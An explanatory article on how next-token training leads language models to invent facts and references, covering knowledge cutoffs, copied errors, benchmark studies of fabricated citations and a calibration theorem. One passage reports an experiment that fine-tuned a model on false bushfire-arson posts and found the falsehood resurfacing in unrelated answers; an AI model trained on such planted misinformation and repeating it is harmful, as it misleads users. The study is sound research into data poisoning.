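# How training on web text leads language models to invent facts and references

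## How a language model is trained and the kinds of false detail it produces

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they answer others with false statements that read just as well, usually called hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is inaccurate or lacks external support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucinations "plausible falsehoods".

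Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). None of the titles was right, and the dissertation dates from 2001.

Language models learn by predicting text, and the text they learn from stops at some date. Explanations of why they give false details rely on both facts.

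### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The string "DEEPSEEK", for example, may be split into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six openly released models, reports a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for the five larger ones. Four of the six were trained on 22 trillion tokens in their first stage. The text came from web crawls, Wikipedia, patents, legal documents and scientific papers, and about 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning that other models had generated them.

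That first stage is pretraining. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up which token really came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to minimise the average of

−log p(next token | text so far).

The loss is near zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) states that every term of this objective rewards agreement with the training text, whether or not that text is true.

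A model with unlimited capacity would predict best by matching the frequencies in its training data. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, calculates a token's frequency as the number of times the text so far appears in the data followed by that token, divided by the number of times that text appears at all. If nine in ten passages that begin the same way continue with the same false claim, the ideal predictor gives the false claim a probability of 0.9. Real models only partly match these frequencies. Izzo compared them with the predictions of models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found near-perfect agreement on about a fifth of a varied sample of inputs, with agreement generally rising with model size. Most long strings occur just once in a corpus, and most users' questions never occur in it word for word. In those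 cases the frequencies provide little or no information, and the model has to rely on patterns from similar text.

Suppose a model must continue "Albert Einstein was born on" and "Mara Ellwick was born on", where Mara Ellwick is an invented name standing for someone the corpus hardly mentions. For simplicity, the example treats each day of the year as a single token and ignores 29 February. The probabilities are illustrative.

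| Continuation | Albert Einstein | Mara Ellwick |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0.97 | 0.0027 |
| all other dates together | 0.02 | 0.9773 |
| anything that is not a date | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Einstein's birthday appears all over the web, so the model gives the right date a probability of 0.97, and its loss there is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. For Ellwick, it has learned only that a date follows "was born on", so it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year. If an obituary in the training data gives her birthday as 9 June, the loss is −ln 0.0027, or about 5.9. A model that put 0.90 on words such as "an unknown date" and shared the remaining 0.10 among the 365 days would have a loss of about 8.2 on the same obituary. Training therefore favours the model that gives a date, and would do so even if 9 June were a misprint.

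To produce an answer, a program has to use these probabilities to choose each token. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the sample a user sees. The program may draw tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy selection). For Ellwick, sampling yields a date 98 times in 100 and the right date fewer than 3 times in 1,000. Greedy selection would give the same date every time, with no better chance of being right.

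Real models behave much like this. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

By then, DeepSeek-V3 had been trained to do more than predict text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a question with another question as readily as with an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. Post-training alters the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin warns against picturing it as a removable filter on top of a neutral core. It can also teach the model to abstain, or decline to answer. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions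 of its largest model, including one for following instructions and abstaining, and merged them. Pretraining therefore supplies a low-loss guess about Mara Ellwick as a starting point, but whether the finished assistant still makes that guess depends on post-training.

### Why the knowledge stops at a date

Whatever a model retains about Einstein's birthday is stored in its parameters, which only training changes. If a user corrects a chatbot, it may give the right answer for the rest of the chat because the correction is now part of the text it is continuing, but its parameters stay the same. Lin distinguishes three places where a product can hold information: the parameters, the context (the current input, including the conversation so far) and external stores such as user profiles, from which software copies material into the context. A chatbot that "remembers" a user from last month is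 using an external store. Its operator may also keep the conversation logs and train a later model on them.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. It usually falls some months before the model's release. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating cutoffs from a model's answers, lists a stated cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and of November 2024 for Grok 3, released in February 2025. It found no stated cutoff for some models, including DeepSeek's.

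A training cutoff limits what a model can answer closed-book, from its parameters alone. With a search tool, software fetches current pages and places their text in the context, and the unchanged model continues from that text. Lin quotes a warning to authors from the academic publisher SAGE that a training cutoff can leave a model with incomplete knowledge. He objects that the risk depends on the whole system, including whether it retrieves current sources and how anyone checks its claims.

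### Copied, outdated and fabricated answers

Some false answers are copied errors, which are false statements in the training text that the model repeats. For example, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis, a popular but false belief. Such errors come from the content of the corpus, because people wrote the falsehoods down and the training objective favours reproducing what people wrote.

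Some of the false details a model produces are facts that have gone out of date. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May. A model whose training text ends in January 2025 can only name Francis as pope when it answers without looking anything up, an answer that was correct for twelve years. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) traces errors of this sort to the static nature of training data. The K2 Team tries to prevent them in post-training. *K2-Horizon* describes replacing the answer to a practice question with a label that means "I don't know" when the answer depends on the present state of something, such as a current statistic or policy.

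A fabrication is a detail that was never true and that the model did not take from a source. The three dissertation titles look like fabrications. The usual explanation is that the training objective favours a specific, plausible continuation, even when the fact is rare in the corpus or missing from it. Cleaning up the corpus would not eliminate fabrications, since Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model can be expected to get some facts wrong even when every training statement is true.

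Most published classifications instead compare an answer with a reference. Alansari and Luqman distinguish factual contradiction, such as naming Jeddah the capital of Saudi Arabia, from factual fabrication, such as naming a "Sarah Collins" as the first person on Mars. These labels are useful for scoring, but they don't identify how an error arose. The model could have copied "Jeddah" from an inaccurate web page or invented the answer. To tell a copied error from an invented one, researchers have to inspect or control the training text.

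### How far copied errors go

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the classic study of copied errors, tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Surprisingly, larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer about not being able to see anything, while the largest gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

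Larger models should give more false answers if better prediction of human text includes better prediction of human mistakes. The scoring could also explain the pattern, because it counted "No comment" as truthful and so favored small models that said little. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid answering. Odd phrasing might also have confused the larger models, since Lin and colleagues had kept many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. When they changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia of the same form, the larger models did better. Copying human mistakes remains the best explanation, but it is inferred from the answers, because nobody altered the training text. The models are also long obsolete, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy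 theories in particular.

An unusual error can sometimes be traced to its source. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". It seems to have arisen when two papers from the 1950s were digitised and the software joined words across neighbouring columns. Decades later it appeared in some Iranian papers, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Given snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced it. Snoswell and colleagues name Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as the likeliest route into the models. It is hard to see how several models would produce this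 phrase independently, so some copying is almost certain. Common Crawl's role is less certain, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in size as well as in training data.

In a newer experiment, researchers went further by controlling the training text. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text, with the same token budget each time. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly with prompts that didn't mention arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers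 from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

Only the passages differed, so the false posts caused the difference. It is unclear how much this result applies to ordinary pretraining. The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, far more than one rumour's share of the web, and the experiment covered one family of claims and one model, with three runs per condition.

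A model can also copy a claim and attach a made-up detail to it in the same sentence. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, and 13 matches neither the number in the posts nor the 24 people charged. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Training on passages with the words "arrests for arson" produced the false story even when the passages gave the correct count of 24.

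The K2 Team leaves most of its synthetic training text unverified, reasoning that an error such as "2+2=5" is a single wrong token among many right ones. That seems sensible for scattered errors, because the correct versions outnumber them. It doesn't hold for a falsehood that many documents repeat in the same words, because the falsehood then outnumbers the correct version.

### Cause and correlation

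Few explanations of false answers have had a test like the bushfire experiment. Sadi and colleagues complain that researchers usually argue for the structural causes of hallucination, such as the training objective, rather than test them. They test these causes by changing one component of a model and keeping the training data the same. In one comparison, they used two models trained on the same corpus, one with attention (the mechanism most current models use to combine information across a text) and one with a different mechanism in its place. Each model answered only 3 of 200 obscure factual questions correctly. Replacing attention made no difference to the score, though with scores that low a modest effect could have gone unseen.

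For each proposed cause, it matters whether researchers have changed it and seen the errors change, or have only observed the two together. Fabrication is harder to test this way, because an invented birthday has no source passage that an experimenter could add or remove. Researchers can count how often a person appears in a corpus and check whether models invent more about people who rarely appear. But little-known people differ from famous ones in other ways too, so researchers cannot tell from the count alone which difference caused the errors.

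## Invented references: 26 models asked to supply a missing citation

A reference is easier to check than a person's birthday, because anyone can look up whether the paper exists and check its authors, journal and year separately. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it.

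The missing reference was an invention that had got into print in 50 of the passages and a real one in the other 19. The models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and none had web search. The prompt asked for a title, authors, journal, year and identifier, which could be a DOI (a permanent code for a document) or the paper's number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The researchers ran two wordings of the prompt repeatedly and collected 24,518 usable responses. They then searched four bibliographic indexes for every title, checked the close matches by hand and sorted the responses into four classes.

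| Class | Definition | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title belongs to a real paper, and an identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | No index contains the title | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

A verifiable reference could still have the wrong authors, journal or year. Only 14.9% of all responses were right in every bibliographic field. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 54.6%, and 11 of the 26 models were below 10%.

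These averages depend on the researchers' choice of models, which included several small ones. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every field right in 31.8%. Newer models also have more recent training data, as Topaz and colleagues point out, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models. The reported rates pool ordinary passages with ones written around papers that don't exist. This may have raised the fabrication rate, because there may be no real paper that fits those passages well. But the results are also generous to the models, because nobody checked whether the real papers they cited supported the sentences.

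Fabrication rates for single models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The rate for Opus 4.8 was low largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated only 13.0%. Apart from Opus 4.8, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined at all often (14.9%), which probably reflects post-training.

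For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 models rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. There was no clear difference between models with openly released parameters and those without.

### Real papers with invented authors

Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. An author list counted as correct if its names matched the real ones in order from the first author on, even if the model stopped early with "et al." Models typically gave the right first author and then made up the others.

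Two models can cite real papers at nearly the same rate but differ greatly in how often they list the right authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same share of verifiable references, 77.6% and 76.6%. Among these verifiable references, the author list was right in 78.7% for Opus 4.6 and 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5.

Models also got identifiers wrong. One gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. PubMed has assigned sequential numbers to tens of millions of papers, so a made-up number usually belongs to some other paper.

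In computer science references too, models get author names wrong more often than any other detail. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references on 50 topics from nine openly available models. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the strongest models, got the authors right in 13.1% of them, the title in 40.2% and the year in 40.6%. Models did better on shorter lists, and best on the first two references in a list, probably because the best-known papers came first.

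Chen and colleagues also compared a base model, Qwen3-30B, with its post-trained version. On lists of 15 references, the two scored within two percentage points of each other on authors, titles, years and venues. This suggests that the inventions originate in pretraining. It doesn't rule out that post-training could reduce them, because the prompt required a fixed number of references in a fixed format and gave the models little opportunity to decline.

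### How one invented reference came together

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) examines the parts of a reference that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented when Niimi asked it for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The cited paper does not exist, but several parts of the reference are real.

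| Field | GPT-4.1's answer | Closest real material |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., & Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, two of the three authors of a 2007 paper on emotions and product preferences |
| Year | 2010 | None identified |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
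| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal, apart from the second comma |
| Volume, issue, pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None identified |

A model writes such a reference from left to right. The format is easy to predict because Niimi's prompt specified it and the training text contains enormous numbers of references laid out the same way. A surname is followed by a comma and an initial, and the last author by a year in brackets. The model can predict almost perfectly what kind of item comes next even when it has little information about which name or number is correct, just as it can predict that a date follows "Mara Ellwick was born on".

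The authors' names come next. Because the request was about marketing, surnames from marketing papers are more probable. After "Chitturi", "Raghunathan" is likely to follow because the two names appear side by side in real references. GPT-4.1 kept the surnames together but gave the initials as P. and B., although both men's first names begin with R. Niimi did not trace the other two authors to any source.

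The title GPT-4.1 gave matches the real 2005 paper's title for four words, up to "Using". The real title continues with the rare phrase "iso-value curves", but GPT-4.1 wrote "Customer Data", which would suit hundreds of marketing papers. After that, no correct ending existed because no paper's title begins that way. The model still had to supply a journal, a volume and page numbers, and it could only choose ones that fitted what it had already written.

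The volume and page numbers in the invented citation are also plausible. Niimi's own reference lists contain two real papers from this journal, one in volume 9 from 2008 and one in volume 14 from 2013, so volume 12 is about right for 2010. Page 1 is where the first article in a volume's first issue would start. The numbers don't refer to a real article, but they are consistent with the journal and with each other, so a reader who only glances at them has no reason to suspect them.

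This sequence is a reconstruction from the finished text. Niimi did not have the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned at each step or the text it was trained on. But the match with a pair of real co-authors and the opening of a real title is unlikely to be a coincidence, and ordinary next-token prediction is enough to explain the sequence.

### Much-cited papers and the order of the fields

If a model invents details it seldom saw in training, it should cite famous papers more accurately. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 records by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some detail wrong, and 17 named no real paper. He used each paper's citation count to estimate how often its details appear in the training text.

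He first split the records at the median of 818 citations and found that the upper half was more accurate. That comparison is partly circular, because an invented paper has no citations of its own, and his averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented records fell in the lower half. A better test uses only the records that named a real paper. Software scored how closely the text of each one resembled the true record, with 1 for a near-identical text. These scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count.

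Niimi reports two thresholds, one near 90 citations and one near 1,200. To get the lower one he rescaled the similarity scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted an S-shaped curve to them:

similarity = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.360 + 0.523 × ln citations)).

The curve reaches 0.5 at about 90 citations, where 0.523 × ln(citations) equals 2.360. Every curve of this shape has such a midpoint, and the improvement here is gradual, from 0.24 at 10 citations to 0.79 at 1,200. It is therefore hard to see 90 citations as a threshold.

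The upper figure comes from the least cited paper that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly, which had 1,248 citations. GPT-4.1 still made errors with far more heavily cited papers. It attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, whose real papers, from 2014 and 2020, are titled "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks". The 2020 version alone has 19,612 citations. Niimi suggests that the model blended several famous papers with similar titles. If so, repetition in the training data helps only when it also makes a paper distinct from similar ones.

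In the 68 partly wrong records, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations and improved above that. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. One typical record had the right title and first author for a 2022 paper on a neural network design called Mega, but it also had four made-up co-authors and a conference that Niimi marks as invented.

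Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many places, such as blog posts and discussions, while the full author list and the page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. This would also explain the pattern Topaz and colleagues found, in which the first author is right and the rest are invented. Neither study counted how often names occur in the training text, so the explanation is a plausible guess. One model and 100 records are also too few to give precise figures. Other researchers have tested the link to frequency using citation counts and the author names for 9,108 papers.

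Differences between academic fields suggest the same thing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three databases. It found no match for 26.6% of citations in language processing and AI, where most papers are free online, and for 50.1% in structural engineering, where most are behind paywalls. All ten models also did worse when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones. Recent papers may postdate a model's knowledge cutoff, but they have also had less time to collect citations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cutoff from that of rarity.

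Naser's percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. He scored each citation from 0 to 100 for agreement with a database record and treated anything below 80 as invented. By that measure, the ten models each invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of their citations, and 41.7% overall. With a threshold of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%, and the overall figure is 17.4%. The lower figures are probably more accurate. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, 71 turned out to be real papers.

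### Why two studies disagree about years

Topaz and colleagues found that the year was correct in 95.8% of verifiable references. Niimi describes publication years as "essentially unlearned", because their accuracy had no relation to the citation count (a correlation of 0.038). He proposes that the model picks a year from the period when the paper's topic was most active, rather than recalling the year for each paper.

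Much of the disagreement comes from which references each study scored. The 95.8% applies only to references with a working identifier, which models reproduce most accurately. Among the partial matches, the year was right in 65.0%. When the two groups are pooled, the year was right for about 87% of all real papers. Niimi instead left out the best references by scoring single fields only in the 68 records that contained an error, which excluded the 15 in which every year was right.

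His prompt probably misled the model as well. It asked for "recent" papers and included a format template with 2023 as the sample year. He prints four faulty records next to the correct versions, and in all four GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, though the papers dated from 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Copying the template, or choosing a year to fit the word "recent", would explain these errors more simply than a hidden estimate of when each topic was active. Computer-science papers also often appear as a preprint in one year and in a journal or at a conference in another, so a defensible year can still fail an exact match.

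A correlation near zero means only that famous papers did no better than obscure ones, so most of the years could still be right. The first version of Niimi's study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), describes the same 100 records and lists the year among the details that GPT-4.1 tended to get right. Models seem to know the year of most papers they know well, and the low correlation seems to be due more to the prompt and the sample. A rerun with a neutral prompt and no sample year would settle whether it is.

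### Whether models copy inventions already in print

Topaz and colleagues used the 50 passages that had carried an invented reference to check for copying. If models pick up invented references from the literature, a model given one of these passages should sometimes reproduce the reference printed in it. This hardly ever happened. The models' titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the printed inventions, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. The 0.34 need not indicate copying, since unrelated titles in the same field share many letters and words.

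So the models were making up new references in these passages. This result is weaker evidence about whether a model would copy an invented reference it had read. The invented references already in print came from an audit of papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, so the older models cannot have seen many of them. A reference that appears in a single paper is also much rarer than the little-cited real papers that GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce.

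Repeating a prompt is another way to check a reference. A model that has learned a reference from its training text should produce it repeatedly, while a model that invents a title could produce any of a vast number of plausible ones and will seldom repeat itself. Naser gave each prompt to each model three times. Citations that appeared in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Agreement between models was an even better filter. Only 16.5% of the titles produced by a single model were real, compared with 87.4% of those produced by two.

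At least one invented reference keeps coming back. Digital Humanities Now's summary *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) describes how Ben Williamson used Google Scholar to track the growing number of papers that cite an article he never wrote. Another Digital Humanities Now summary, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, identifies the article as "Education Governance and Datafication", credited to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, and describes such references as combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

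The same invented reference could recur because people copy entries from one another's reference lists, or because models trained on those lists repeat them. Different models could also invent it separately. A narrow subject has few prominent authors and keywords, so there are far fewer likely titles, and the most probable combination will come up repeatedly. Finding out which happened would require checking whether the reference was in a model's training text before the model first produced it.

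### Invented references in published papers

Authors can catch invented references before they publish, so the rates in these tests are weak evidence of how many get published. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 across the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. The researchers examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers.

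Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references from a rise in unmatched ones, without identifying individual fakes. Some real references never match a database, because software misreads the title or no index covers the source. The researchers therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use, found it fairly stable until late 2022, and attributed the later increase to invention. By August 2025 the excess over the earlier share was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Their data ended that month, and they assumed that the trend continued to December. Almost two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they had sampled one paper in ten.

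An audit that counted individual fakes found far fewer. Topaz and other colleagues published it in *The Lancet* in May 2026, and it supplied the 50 published fabricated references for their test of the 26 models. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from a little over three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number in a single month for PubMed Central alone. The methods explain at least part of the gap. The *Lancet* audit considered only references that came with an identifier, and flagged one only if the identifier led to a different paper and no database contained the title. Its total is also a minimum because, according to Practical Neurology, the audit team estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated but not how many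 fakes they had missed.

Both studies found a steep rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Neither study can show that a language model wrote any particular reference. The *Lancet* study lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible sources. Zhao and colleagues subtract the old rate, which removes errors that were always there but would not remove an increase in fraud that began at the same time. Automatic checkers cannot settle individual cases either. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 problematic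 references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones.

Still, language models are the most likely cause of most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern from paper to paper. The author names in invented references also fit a program that favours frequent names. When those names matched real researchers, the researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A paper mill that used a language model would leave the same traces, so fraud and AI are compatible explanations.

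The tests on models avoid this problem, because the researchers know that a model wrote each reference. But researchers have difficulty explaining why one model invents more references than another, because commercial models differ in size, training text, knowledge cutoff and post-training all at once. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not isolate the effects of size or training.

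Chen and colleagues also identified 78 neurons, the network's small computing units, in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that tended to be more active when the author names were wrong. Switching them off raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%, while switching off 78 random neurons lowered it to 15.3%. Each condition involved only about 100 references, so the gain was about six author lists. If the gain holds up in a larger test, it will show that these neurons contribute to the errors, though not what in the training text made them do so.

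## Birthdays: why a model trained only on true statements still errs

A birthday is easier to analyse than a reference because it is a single detail with 365 possible values, leaving out 29 February, and can't be worked out from other facts about the person. The three wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday could have come from mistakes on the web, but Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well will invent some facts even if every statement in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know".

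The proof has to allow for programs that never err. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, but it predicts ordinary text very badly. Another that recites random documents from an error-free corpus is never wrong, but it gives no probability to true statements missing from the corpus. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the distribution of true text would avoid both problems, but it would need an impossibly large corpus to learn from. The theorem is relevant to models that fit the distribution well after seeing a limited sample.

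### Using a text generator as a true-or-false test

Writing a true statement seems at least as hard as recognising one, because a writer has to pick it out from many false candidates. Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

V is the set of valid statements, which includes honest abstentions, and E is the set of plausible false ones. The bars denote the number of statements in a set. The training text has a probability distribution p, which gives no probability to E, and the model has distribution p̂. The error rate is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a statement the model generates is false.

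The misclassification rate is the share of items the model labels wrongly in an imaginary test. Half of the items are true statements drawn from p, and half are false statements picked at random from E. The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, which is the probability each false statement would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over E.

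The last symbol, δ, is the difference between how often statements above that threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. If they make up 80% of what the model generates but only 60% of the training text, δ is 0.2.

The model can fail the test by labelling a false statement valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates a mislabelled one with a probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

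It can also fail by giving a true statement too little probability. Suppose that statements below the threshold make up 30% of the training text. Then they must also make up 30% of the model's output, give or take δ. True statements can account for only a small part of that 30%, at most the |V|/|E| in the formula, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold is false.

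As an illustration, take a training text that states people's birthdays, mentions everyone equally often and never abstains. A model has learned the right date for half of the people and nothing about the other half. Each person has 364 false dates and two valid statements (the true date and an abstention), so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. The misclassification rate is 0.25 in each of these cases:

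| What the model does about the unfamiliar half | δ | Lower bound on the error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 0 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| Settles on one random date for each person | 0.499 | None | 0.499 |
| Always abstains | 0.5 | None | 0 |

The inequality guarantees errors only for the model that spreads its probability across dates, and that model's error rate is close to the minimum the inequality allows. The model that settles on one date has a large δ, which removes the guarantee, but it is wrong just as often.

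### Why training keeps δ small

δ measures a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is calibrated too. Likewise, a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

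Kalai and colleagues show that the pretraining loss penalises a large δ. Call the set of statements above the threshold A, so that δ is the gap between p̂(A), its share of the model's output, and p(A), its share of the training text. Now multiply the probability of every statement in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The average loss changes by

ln(1 − p̂(A) + s × p̂(A)) − p(A) × ln s.

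At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If p̂(A) is 80% and p(A) is 60%, the slope is 0.2, so lowering s reduces the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 0.375, where A makes up 60% of the output and δ is zero. Whenever δ is above zero, some adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and training should find it if the model is flexible enough to make it.

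The calculation uses the average loss over everything p could produce, while real training minimises the loss on the training text. The program that recites its corpus has a very low loss on that corpus but a large δ. The argument therefore covers models that also predict new text well, which is what developers want from pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that the probabilities the base GPT-4 model gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and that reinforcement learning made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala point out that this test covers questions with a few fixed answers, whereas their theorem concerns facts a model generates freely. The GPT-4 results therefore make a small δ plausible, but they don't measure it.

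### Estimating what the corpus left out

Applying the inequality to birthdays requires knowing how often the model will be asked about a person whose birthday is missing from its corpus. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of probability, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once.

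Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements, with five about Einstein, two about Marie Curie and one each about three other people. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the remaining nine don't mention the person it was about. The next statement drawn from the same source should therefore have roughly a 30% chance of being about someone new.

This share is the singleton rate, or sr. Kalai and colleagues sometimes describe it loosely as a share of facts, but their definition divides by the number of training examples. In the small corpus, three of the five people (60%) appear once, but the singleton rate is 30% because there are ten examples. Examples in which the text abstains don't count as singletons.

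The theorem allows for a model that gets the singletons right. If one obituary gives Mara Ellwick's birthday, a model could memorise it and answer correctly. Singletons matter because a corpus that states many people's birthdays only once probably omits many other people's birthdays entirely. Real models may also fail to learn a date they have seen only once, which would add errors.

For their formal result, Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. The training text gives either that answer or an abstention. Under these assumptions, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the text contains no information about the date, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn after training.

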